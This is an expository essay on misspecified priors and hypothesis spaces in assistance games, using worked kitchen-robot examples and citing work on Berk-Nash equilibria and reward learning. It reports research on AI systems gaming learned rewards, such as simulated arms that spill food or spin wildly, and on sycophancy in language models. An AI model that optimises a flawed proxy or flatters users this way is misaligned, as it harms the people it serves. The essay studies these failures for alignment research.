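# Misspecified priors and hypothesis spaces in assistance games

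## What the robot assumes in an assistance game, and what can be wrong

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose wishes it does not fully know. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to work that out from what the human does, while also being useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard definition, and many researchers still call it CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of inferring the reward behind someone's behaviour.

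The case for assistance games starts from how badly people specify what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) cite a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up. In an assistance game, the robot isn't given the reward and starts out unsure of it, which gives it a reason to watch, to ask and, in a variant called the off-switch game, to let a person shut it down. Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, has argued that such games could form the core of a way to control superintelligent AI. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) cite his argument in *AssistanceZero* as one of their reasons for working on these games. The case holds only if the true reward is among those the robot considers and the robot's model of how people choose is right.

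### One trip to the kitchen

Ruth and a household robot are clearing the table after dinner. She mainly wants either nothing broken or the job done quickly. The reward parameter, θ, equals *care* in the first case and *speed* in the second. Ruth knows θ, but the robot does not. The robot's hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of values to which it gives nonzero probability, here both of them. Its prior is the probability it gives each value in Θ before it has observed anything, in this example one half each.

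Ruth acts. The robot sees what she did, revises its probabilities and then acts, and both receive the reward that θ determines. The full definition also includes the possible states of the room, a rule for how actions change them, and a discount on later rewards. Under this definition, both players know the prior.

Ruth can carry a single glass or a loaded tray. A trip is worth 1 to her if it suits her θ and 0 if it does not. She takes a single glass. To learn anything from that, the robot needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the noisily rational or Boltzmann human, who picks better options more often without always picking the best:

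P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′; θ)), summing over every c′ in C

Here c is the option she took, C is the choice set (everything she could have taken) and R(c; θ) is the reward of c if θ is true. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly reward influences her choice. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices become close to perfect. Some papers use the reciprocal of β, so larger numbers mean more noise, and a reader has to invert their values before comparing them with those in other papers.

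With β = 1, a Ruth who wants care takes the single glass with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. A Ruth who wants speed takes it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the robot's probabilities after the observation:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) · P(θ′), summing over every θ′ in Θ

The probability of *care* is then (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or 0.73. A second trip with a single glass would raise it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. If Ruth does want one of these two things and does choose in this way, 0.95 is the right probability for the robot to assign after three such trips.

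The robot now has ten trips of its own to make. Carrying single glasses is worth 10 in total under *care* and 0 under *speed*, and using trays is the reverse. A padded rack, which is fairly safe and fairly quick, is worth 6 under either. At even odds, single glasses and trays each have an expected reward of 5, so the robot uses the rack. After the robot sees Ruth's first trip, the expected reward for single glasses rises to 7.3, so it switches to them. The robot hedges at first and then stops because it maximises expected reward over the posterior, without a separate rule for caution.

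Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game always has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ. This makes solutions much easier to compute. But an error in those probabilities directly affects the robot's behaviour, because an optimal robot uses no other information about what Ruth wants.

### What the designer has to supply

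The designer supplied everything in that calculation except the single glass. The designer of a real system must likewise supply the hypothesis space, the prior weights within it, the formula that turns θ into a reward, the choice set, and the rule for choosing from it, and can get any of them wrong.

The hypothesis space can omit what the person wants. Suppose a baby is asleep upstairs and Ruth wants quiet. She carries one glass at a time because trays rattle. *Quiet* is not in Θ, so the robot learns *care* instead. It brings the glasses over safely one by one, then noisily tips the cutlery into a steel sink. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that robots that track uncertainty reason about which of their hypotheses is correct, but never about whether any of them is.

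Even a very large Θ can leave out what the human wants. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had fewer than twenty. Each goal is a complete arrangement of blocks in a small grid, so none of them can express a player's wish to build the roof herself. Human goals also change. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", refines it to a vanilla cake for twelve and then adds that it must contain no dairy. The standard game assumes one fixed goal from a list written in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows θ to change every round, but θ must still come from a finite set.

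The prior weights can do harm even when the truth is in Θ and the human model is correct. If the robot had started with only 0.2 on *care*, one single glass would have raised that to 0.40, and the rack would still have been its best option (6 against 5.95 for trays). Ruth would have needed a second trip to change the robot's choice, and some games allow the person only one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side; the second needs one at the side and one on top. Placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the first shape and one of two correct moves for the second, so observing it can at most double the odds of the first. A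 prior of 1/4 becomes 0.4. If the prior is below 1/3, no single action can raise the probability of the first shape past 1/2, however rational the robot takes the person to be, so when the person wants the first shape, the robot completes the wrong one whatever the person does.

The robot also assumes a formula that turns θ, which is just a label or a list of numbers, into a reward, and this formula can be wrong. Suppose the formula for *care* counts broken pieces, and so treats a jam jar and a grandmother's crystal alike. The robot can then be completely and correctly certain that Ruth wants care and still carry the wrong things first. In the Minecraft game, the formula adds a point for each correct block that either player places or removes and subtracts a point for each wrong one. This is easy to compute, but it leaves out whether the player enjoyed the game.

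The choice set enters the Boltzmann formula through the denominator and is easy to overlook. Suppose the tray was in the dishwasher, so Ruth had no alternative to carrying a single glass. Her trip is then no evidence about θ, and the posterior should stay at 0.5. A robot that thinks she chose not to use a tray still arrives at 0.73. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the Boltzmann formula fits many kinds of human behaviour once someone specifies the options. Their examples range from demonstrations to switching the robot off (where the alternative was to do nothing). They also warned that nobody observes an implicit choice set, so the designer may get it wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that some of these mistakes do little damage, while others lead the robot to the opposite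 of the correct conclusion.

The robot's last assumption is about how the person chooses. The Boltzmann model has respectable origins in psychology and economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out one reading, in which each option has a utility and the person perceives it with some random error. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person who settles for good enough, as the distribution that assumes least beyond that. The designer still has to pick β, and with β = 5 instead of 1, Ruth's one glass would have moved the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.993. Assuming that the person chooses perfectly can also make the robot learn less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a simulated robot expected its teacher to be, measured regret against a robot that knew θ, and found that regret was lowest at middling values. A robot that expects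 random behaviour learns nothing from its teacher. If it expects flawless behaviour instead, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that would lead to the same flawless path.

People also depart from the model for good reasons. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is the weight a person puts on paperclips as against staples. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If she were working alone, her best choice would be two staples. But a robot that expects her to act that way would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 of reward on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. A sensible person who understands the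 robot will therefore not behave as it assumes.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games and measured how well several human models predicted the players' actions, using cross entropy (lower is better). A model trained to pursue the goal with some randomness, as an approximation to the Boltzmann human, scored 12.23 on people building alone. The best model trained to imitate recorded play scored 1.89. The near-rational model also played far better than people do, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes compared with their 25%. Five players in one video game is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

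The robot's model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process behind the human's behaviour, because the rewards it considers or its model of the human are wrong. Badly chosen prior weights alone are not misspecification, because evidence can correct them as long as the right hypothesis has nonzero weight.

### Small, zero and indistinguishable

Bayes' rule multiplies. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million can climb, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. Here is the robot's probability for *care* if Ruth carries a single glass on every trip, with β = 1:

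| Prior on *care* | After 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real β = 1 Ruth would take the tray about one time in four, which slows things down. Each trip then adds 0.46 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds on the truth. Starting from 1%, the robot needs about ten trips to reach even odds; starting from one in a million, it needs about thirty. So a small prior is cheap to correct, provided that certain standard conditions hold: the truth is in Θ, the model of Ruth's choices is right, the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and she gets enough trips before the robot does something it cannot undo. (Where θ is a continuous quantity, every single value has probability zero, and what counts is whether the prior gives some weight to every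 neighbourhood of the true one.)

If *quiet* is missing from Θ, the robot can't learn it from thirty trips or even thirty thousand. Its probabilities must still add up to one, so they concentrate on whichever wrong reward best predicts Ruth's trips.

Non-identifiability is a separate problem that can arise even when all the robot's assumptions are correct. A reward is non-identifiable when another reward in Θ gives the same probability to everything the robot could observe. If we put *quiet* back in and it predicts exactly the same trips as *care*, each observation multiplies the probabilities of both by the same number, so the odds between them stay the same as in the prior. The opening move of the block game is uninformative for the same reason. The person has to put down a first block whichever shape they want, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it. The true reward still keeps its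 share of the probability, which it could not do if its prior were zero, and the robot is right to remain uncertain.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under the standard models of choice, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. They found no such guarantee for a new environment. For example, *care* and *quiet* lead to the same trips across the dining room but to different choices with the cutlery.

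Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, sort the ambiguities by what it would take to remove them. Some don't need to be removed, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best action unchanged. Others disappear once the robot has watched a person act well in enough different environments. The bad kind appears when the robot does not know how the person chooses. In the Boltzmann formula β and R occur only as a product, so a Ruth with reward R and β = 1 behaves exactly like a Ruth with reward −R and β = −1, who wants the glasses smashed and reliably picks the option that serves her worst. The robot could not tell the two apart however many trips it watched, in however many kitchens. Designers rule out the second Ruth in advance by assuming a model of how people choose in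 which β is positive, but Skalse and Abate doubt that any such model will ever be free of error.

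## Why more evidence can make the robot certain of a wrong reward

A robot whose Θ omits the true reward usually becomes confident in a wrong one, even though no reward in Θ predicts the human very well. This happens because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and even a slight advantage in prediction adds up with every observation.

### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write P(c) for the true probability that the human makes choice c, to set against P(c | θ), the robot's prediction. The divergence of θ is

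D(θ) = Σ P(c) · ln[P(c) / P(c | θ)], summing over every c in C

The logarithm compares the two probabilities for a single choice, and the sum averages this comparison over the human's actual choices. D(θ) is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If θ assigns zero probability to a choice the human sometimes makes, D(θ) is infinite.

Now suppose the robot has two hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂, both wrong, and has watched n choices. Dividing Bayes' rule for θ₁ by Bayes' rule for θ₂ and taking logarithms gives

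ln[P(θ₁ | data) / P(θ₂ | data)] = ln[P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] + Σ ln[P(cᵢ | θ₁) / P(cᵢ | θ₂)], summing over i = 1 to n

The left side is the log-odds. Zero means even odds, 3 means that the robot is about 95% sure of θ₁, 7 means 99.9%, and negative values favour θ₂ in the same way. Each choice adds one term to the sum. If the choices are independent draws from one distribution, the law of large numbers brings the average term close to its expected value. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out that value by dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by P(c), which leaves their ratio unchanged:

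Σ P(c) · ln[P(c | θ₁) / P(c | θ₂)] = D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)

Over n observations, the log-odds change by about n · (D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)). If θ₁ has the smaller divergence, the log-odds grow in proportion to n and the probability of θ₂ shrinks exponentially. Because only the difference between the divergences matters, two nearly correct hypotheses, with divergences of 0.01 and 0.11, make the robot certain at the same average rate as two very inaccurate ones, with 5.01 and 5.11. The prior doesn't prevent this, because it adds only a fixed amount to the log-odds, which keep growing with the evidence.

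Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, as evidence accumulates, the posterior of a learner with a false model becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If there is only one such hypothesis, the learner's probability for it goes to 1. In an assistance game, that hypothesis is the best-fitting wrong reward.

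The theorem is about a passive learner, and according to Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, it mainly requires that the learner does not control the observations and that their order carries no information. For a finite Θ, it is enough that the human's choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that at least one hypothesis gives some probability to everything the human does. A continuous Θ needs further conditions, for example that the predictions change smoothly with θ and that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the best fit. Using a very large hypothesis space does not avoid the problem, because Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of the theorem for spaces that no finite list of numbers can describe. In these spaces, the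 speed of concentration depends on how complex the space is and how much prior probability lies near the best fit.

### Quick, tidy and quiet

Every evening the robot watches Ruth clear up in one of two ways, a quick one (A) or a tidy one (B). She wants quiet, so she always picks the quieter way. Which way is quieter depends on the dishes, and A is quieter on 55% of days, independently of other days. The robot considers only "wants quick", under which A is worth 1 more than B, and "wants tidy", under which A is worth 1 less than B. It gives them equal prior probability and assumes β = 1.

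The robot again predicts A with probability 0.73 under "wants quick" and 0.27 under "wants tidy". The logarithm of their ratio is 1, so every A adds 1 to the log-odds in favour of "wants quick" and every B subtracts 1. On average, the log-odds rise by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 a day. This equals the difference between the divergences, which are 0.175 for "wants tidy" and 0.075 for "wants quick".

After 1,000 days the log-odds average 100, with a standard deviation of about 31. Even a robot two standard deviations below that average puts the odds of "wants quick" at about 10^16 to 1. When the robot takes over the clearing up, it picks A every time. A is the noisier way on 45% of days, a mistake Ruth would never have made if she were choosing for herself.

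The certainty also removes the robot's reason to ask her. At even odds, a blind choice has a 50% chance of losing 1, so the robot expects to gain 0.5 a day from finding out what she wants. At log-odds of 100, it expects to gain about 4 × 10^−44.

With a correct model the average rise would be 0.46, as it was for the trips to the kitchen, so the missing hypothesis slows the robot's progress toward certainty by a factor of between four and five but does not stop it. Starting the robot at 99% on "wants tidy" delays certainty by another 46 days on average. Tempered updating, which counts each observation as only a fraction of an observation, would also slow the drift without changing its direction.

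In the example, the robot predicts Ruth worse at the end than at the beginning. With equal odds on its two hypotheses, it expects A half the time, and that forecast has a divergence of only 0.005. Once it is certain of "wants quick", it expects A 73% of the time, and the divergence is 0.075, fifteen times as large. This breaks no guarantee that Bayes' rule offers. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the guarantee. If one measures error by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a Bayesian's total error exceeds that of any hypothesis h in its prior by at most ln(1/P(h)). Here that is ln 2, or about 0.69, over the robot's whole lifetime, so the robot does almost as well as the best single hypothesis on its list. The guarantee does not ensure that the robot does as well as a mixture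 of its hypotheses, or that the best one predicts well.

The essay also warns that when the prior excludes the truth, estimates of latent variables (hidden quantities behind the observations) can be bad even if the predictions are excellent. If the robot considers every possible reward gap between A and B instead of just +1 and −1, it converges on a gap of 0.2 in favour of A, which predicts that Ruth will pick A on 55% of days. Its forecasts of how often she picks A are now perfect, but it still concludes that she mildly prefers quick, so it picks A every evening.

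Berk's theorem also requires the robot's model to allow for Ruth choosing imperfectly. If the robot assumed she always chose perfectly, "wants quick" would give B zero probability and "wants tidy" would give A zero probability. After one A and one B, both hypotheses would be impossible, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

If A is quieter on exactly 50% of days, the two hypotheses have the same divergence (0.120) and the log-odds have no drift. The log-odds still move up or down by 1 every day, and these random steps tend to carry them away from their starting point. Their standard deviation after n days is √n, which is again about 31 after 1,000 days. The table gives the share of robots that would be at least 95% sure of each hypothesis.

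| Days watched | A quieter on 55%: sure of quick | A quieter on 55%: sure of tidy | A quieter on 50%: sure of quick | A quieter on 50%: sure of tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| 100 | 76% | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 46% | 46% |

In the balanced case, 92% of robots are sure of a conclusion after 1,000 days, and which one they reach is due to chance alone. Two identical robots in identical households can reach opposite conclusions. Neither conclusion is permanent, because a balanced random walk always returns to zero eventually, but this can take a very long time. About half of the robots would not return to even odds at any point between day 500 and day 1,000. Berk gave an example of this kind of failure, in which the posterior never converges, whereas with a correct model it would have converged to the truth.

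In the first row of the table, one robot in seven is sure of "wants tidy" after a month, despite the drift in favour of "wants quick". More watching would move these robots to "wants quick", which is also wrong but is the better of the two answers. Their next actions determine whether they get to keep watching.

### When the robot's own actions shape what it sees

So far the robot has been a spectator. In an assistance game it also acts, and its actions change what the human does afterwards.

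Suppose the robot now starts the clearing up each evening in whichever way it thinks Ruth wants, picking at random when the odds are even, and she can make it switch. Switching is a nuisance, so when the robot picks the noisier way, she corrects it only half the time. The robot does not know this and treats the way used at the end of the evening as her free choice. If it starts with A, the evening ends with A whenever A is quieter (55%) and in half of the other cases (22.5%), for a total of 77.5%. The log-odds then rise by 0.55 a day towards "wants quick". If it starts with B, the evening ends with B 72.5% of the time, and the log-odds fall by 0.45 a day towards "wants tidy".

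Each belief now reinforces itself. A robot that leans towards "wants tidy" starts with B, mostly sees B, and becomes surer. From even odds, about 56% of robots end up certain of "wants quick" and 44% certain of "wants tidy", although Ruth is the same in every kitchen. The robot's own behaviour has also greatly improved the fit of "wants tidy", which is wrong but now matches the data almost perfectly. It predicts that B will survive on 73.1% of evenings, and B actually survives on 72.5%, a divergence of about 0.0001.

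Economists have studied this kind of learner for decades, usually as a firm or consumer with mistaken beliefs about the market. Esponda and Pouzo generalised the theory. In their model, an agent repeatedly picks an action, sees a consequence and updates by Bayes' rule over a set of hypotheses that may not include the truth. Because the agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, Esponda and Pouzo weight the divergence of each hypothesis by how often the agent takes each action. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and it puts all its probability on the hypotheses that fit best given that behaviour. The clearing-up game has two equilibria in which the robot does the same thing every evening. In one it always starts with A and is certain of "wants quick", and in the other it always starts with B and is certain of "wants tidy".

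They proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The proof assumes that agents maximise their immediate payoff and that these payoffs are subject to small random shocks. An extension covers agents who plan ahead, provided that hypotheses which fit equally well make the same predictions.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The performances are independent and the feedback has no effect, so a bad performance tends to be followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one. The instructor overlooks this regression to the mean and attributes the change to her feedback. Dishonest feedback damages her reputation in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If the damage is twice that distance, with performances measured in standard deviations, then in equilibrium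 she criticises everything below +0.88. That is about 81% of performances, whereas honest feedback would mean criticising half. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43. Both figures match the average changes in her records, so longer records would only make her more certain of them.

Other learners never settle on one action, because each action produces evidence against the belief that led to it. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The low price earns much more revenue, 68 against 20. But the monopolist considers only demand curves that are a little too low and too flat. Whichever price it sticks to, the best-fitting curve predicts more revenue from the other. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 once in 36 times and 2 otherwise,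 and believes that the two prices earn the same. Its best-fitting curve predicts 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, so it is wrong about both of the prices it keeps charging.

Fudenberg and colleagues analysed when beliefs settle for a learner with exactly two hypotheses, both false. They showed that the log-odds drift at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences, as in the earlier formula, except that the divergences now depend on the current action. Whether certainty in a hypothesis can last depends on the sign of the drift under the action that a learner certain of it would choose. If that action produces evidence for the hypothesis, the certainty is attracting, meaning that beliefs have a positive chance of converging to it. If it produces evidence against the hypothesis, beliefs converge to it with probability zero. In the clearing-up game both certainties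 are attracting.

In their main example, both certainties are repelling. A seller can charge a high, middle or low price. One theory of demand predicts profits of 1, 0 and −3 from these prices, and the other predicts −3, 0 and 1. The true profits are −1.3, −0.3 and −1.3. When the seller trusts the first theory, she charges the high price and gets −1.3, which is closer to the second theory's prediction of −3 than to the first's prediction of 1, so her belief moves toward the second theory. When she trusts the second theory, she charges the low price and again gets −1.3, which moves her belief back toward the first. Both theories predict 0 at the middle price, so the −0.3 she gets there counts equally against both and her odds don't change.

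An impatient seller, who cares little about the future, settles on the middle price. A patient seller expects to gain a lot from finding out which theory is true, so she alternates between the high and low prices forever and earns 1 less per period than the impatient seller. Patience helps learners whose prior includes the truth. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if the two certain beliefs lead to informative actions, a sufficiently patient learner ends up with the best action. Assistance games are attractive partly because they give the robot an incentive to ask and experiment, but the robot calculates the value of information from the hypotheses it has. If all of them are wrong, it can keep asking and experimenting at a loss to find out which one is right.

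Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that such a learner would notice something was wrong. They reply that a strict Bayesian never has to reject the seller's theories, because every sequence of observations has some probability under them. They also suggest reading their results as describing what happens before a less strict learner runs a test. There is usually a misfit for a test to find. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that when even the smallest divergence is above zero, every best-fitting hypothesis mispredicts the feedback from some action the learner actually takes. Checking the model against the data can expose a robot that expects A on 73% of days and sees it on 55%. But the misfit can be tiny, and telling 73.1% from 72.5% with reasonable confidence would take about sixty years of daily observations.

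Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to language models. They treat a chatbot trained on human ratings as a learner whose hypotheses don't separate approval from accuracy. They derive that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) either becomes stable or alternates with honest answers, depending on the rewards. To find every behaviour that could persist, they start with all possible actions, delete those that no belief learnable from the remaining actions would justify, and repeat. They call a system safe only if every behaviour left at the end is acceptable. The clearing-up robot fails this test because starting with B every evening is never deleted. They report that experiments on six model families reproduced the predicted patterns. The experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether a language model arrives at it by anything like Bayesian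 updating over a fixed set of hypotheses.

The economic results carry over only partly to assistance games. The formula for the drift applies directly because it needs only the probability of each observation under each action, but the theorems about the long run assume more. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) narrows the possible outcomes to equilibria in which the action is optimal under every best-fitting hypothesis, and both of the clearing-up robot's steady routines meet that condition. But in most of this work the learner sees its own payoff, which the robot in an assistance game never does, and the world behaves the same way throughout. Ruth, however, may start correcting the robot every time if she realises that her occasional corrections mislead it. The evening then ends with A on 55% of days whichever way the robot begins, and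 the log-odds drift towards "wants quick" at 0.1 a day, as they did when the robot only watched.

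## Reward features the robot cannot represent

The robots in the kitchen chose between whole rewards, such as *care* and *speed*. Many systems instead build the reward from features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome such as speed or distance from a table, and learn how much weight the person puts on each. Such a robot may have nearly all the right features but lack one. The missing feature still affects what the person does, and the robot attributes that effect to whichever of its own features are correlated with the missing one.

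### Deriving the error

Suppose Ruth rates the clearing up with a number every evening. Her rating r depends on the pace of the work, a, and on the noise, m, both measured as differences from their averages:

r = w_a · a + w_m · m + ε

The weights w_a and w_m are what the robot ought to learn, and ε is random error unrelated to pace. The robot has no microphone, so it fits r ≈ ŵ · a and picks the ŵ with the smallest total squared error. With enough ratings, this is the covariance of pace and rating divided by the variance of pace. Substituting Ruth's formula for r gives

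ŵ = Cov(a, r) / Var(a) = w_a + w_m · δ, where δ = Cov(a, m) / Var(a)

Here δ is the slope from a regression of noise on pace, which is how much noise increases on average with each extra unit of pace. Statisticians call the term w_m · δ omitted-variable bias.

Ruth likes a brisk pace and dislikes noise twice as much, so her true reward is 1·a − 2·m. If δ is 0.8, the robot learns a weight of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and concludes that she dislikes a brisk pace. If δ were 0.5, the two terms would cancel and she would seem indifferent to pace.

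As with "wants quick", more evidence only makes the robot more confident in its mistake. If pace and noise both have a variance of 1 and ε is negligible, then after 100 ratings the true weight of 1 is more than thirteen standard errors from −0.6.

A robot with several features divides the effect of the noise among them according to how well each helps predict the noise, so features that Ruth doesn't care about can get weight too. If the robot also counts steel pans, which clatter, it will probably infer that she dislikes pans.

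The wrong sign does no harm as long as working faster is what makes the noise. Each extra unit of pace then really does cost Ruth 0.6 on balance, so the robot is right to slow down. But suppose she lines the steel sink with rubber, and the noise stays at its old average whatever the pace:

| Pace | Reward the robot predicts | Ruth's average reward, steel sink | Ruth's average reward, rubber-lined sink |
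|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a = −2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Fast (a = +2) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 2 |

The robot still works slowly, and Ruth is now 4 worse off than if it had worked fast. A robot that obeyed her when she told it to hurry would have avoided this loss even without a feature for noise. The correlation can also fail without any change to the kitchen. If the noise came from guests, and Ruth happened to clear up faster when guests were there, a slower robot would not make them quieter, and she would be worse off from the first evening.

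### Choices instead of ratings

The formula is exact for ratings fitted by least squares but not for Boltzmann choices, because the probability of a choice is a nonlinear function of reward. Suppose Ruth compares two evenings, and the one that is a unit faster is also noisier, by 0.2 half the time and by 1.4 the other half. The average difference in noise is 0.8, as before. With β = 1, she chooses the faster evening with probability 0.65 when the difference is 0.2 and 0.14 when it is 1.4, or 0.39 overall. A robot that sees only pace needs a weight of ln(0.39/0.61), about −0.43, to reproduce the overall probability.

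A missing feature can distort what the robot learns from choices even when it is uncorrelated with everything the robot measures. If the faster evening is as likely to be quieter by 1 as noisier by 1, the robot would learn the correct weight of 1 on pace from ratings, but only 0.45 from choices. The variation in noise level makes Ruth's choices look more random, and a robot with a fixed β can only explain that by assuming that she cares less about pace.

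With two options, the Boltzmann model is also called the Bradley-Terry model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines what this model learns from people who don't attend to everything. When their choices carry little information, the fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds of those choices, so a linear formula approximates it fairly well. The fit also weights each pair of options by how often the designer asks about it. In one example, it ranks option B above option A even though the person would judge A best after thinking it over.

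### The same error in trained systems

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how a missing feature affects reward learning. They trained a neural network to predict which of two attempts by a simulated robot arm to feed a patient was better, using labels from a known reward, and then trained the arm to maximise the network's output. The arm succeeded 97% of the time when the network could observe everything that affected the true reward, but 4% of the time when the network could not observe the food. In the second case, the arm brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network had put extra weight on part of the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the arm's commands that did not affect the true reward. An arm trained on the true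 reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the arm's inability to observe the food.

More recent work has found similar substitutions. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn to take a laptop into account from corrections to its movements. All the models tested learned to respond to the starting positions of the laptop and a cup, which doesn't help once someone moves the laptop. In language models, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models that struggle to learn whether a mathematical answer is correct and rely on how detailed the solution is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adds that such surface cues do predict which response people chose in the training data. Testing on more data of the same kind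 would therefore not expose the problem.

Better data can break the correlation. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues for controlling hidden factors while collecting preferences, instead of using whatever comparisons are available. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people to give a reason with each choice and reports that this significantly reduces reliance on irrelevant features.

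Even when a robot can represent a feature, demonstrations may not show whether the person cares about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the cup. In a study with twelve people, demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 (on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst trajectories) when the robot first named the neglected feature, but made it worse by 0.018 without guidance. The gain is small, and the method requires the feature to be among the robot's candidates already. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons to resolve the same ambiguity and makes the same assumption.

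### Why strong optimisation makes omissions costly

Tien and colleagues trained another simulated arm to reach for a target. The learned reward scored the better of two attempts higher 96.6% of the time on new data, but the arm trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Faster joint movement had correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight, and the arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun extremely fast. A small error in a weight has little effect within the range of the training data, but the effect can become large when an optimiser pushes the feature far outside that range.

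*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omitting anything the person values from the robot's reward eventually harms the person. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot gets a fixed proxy reward that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

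"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the robot's reward ignores is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little further to raise an attribute that the reward counts.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't go below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the proxy rises throughout. Utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when the first two are at 7.07 and the others are at zero.

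The main theorem has two conditions. First, for any utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, utility eventually drops to u or below, however low u is, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it.

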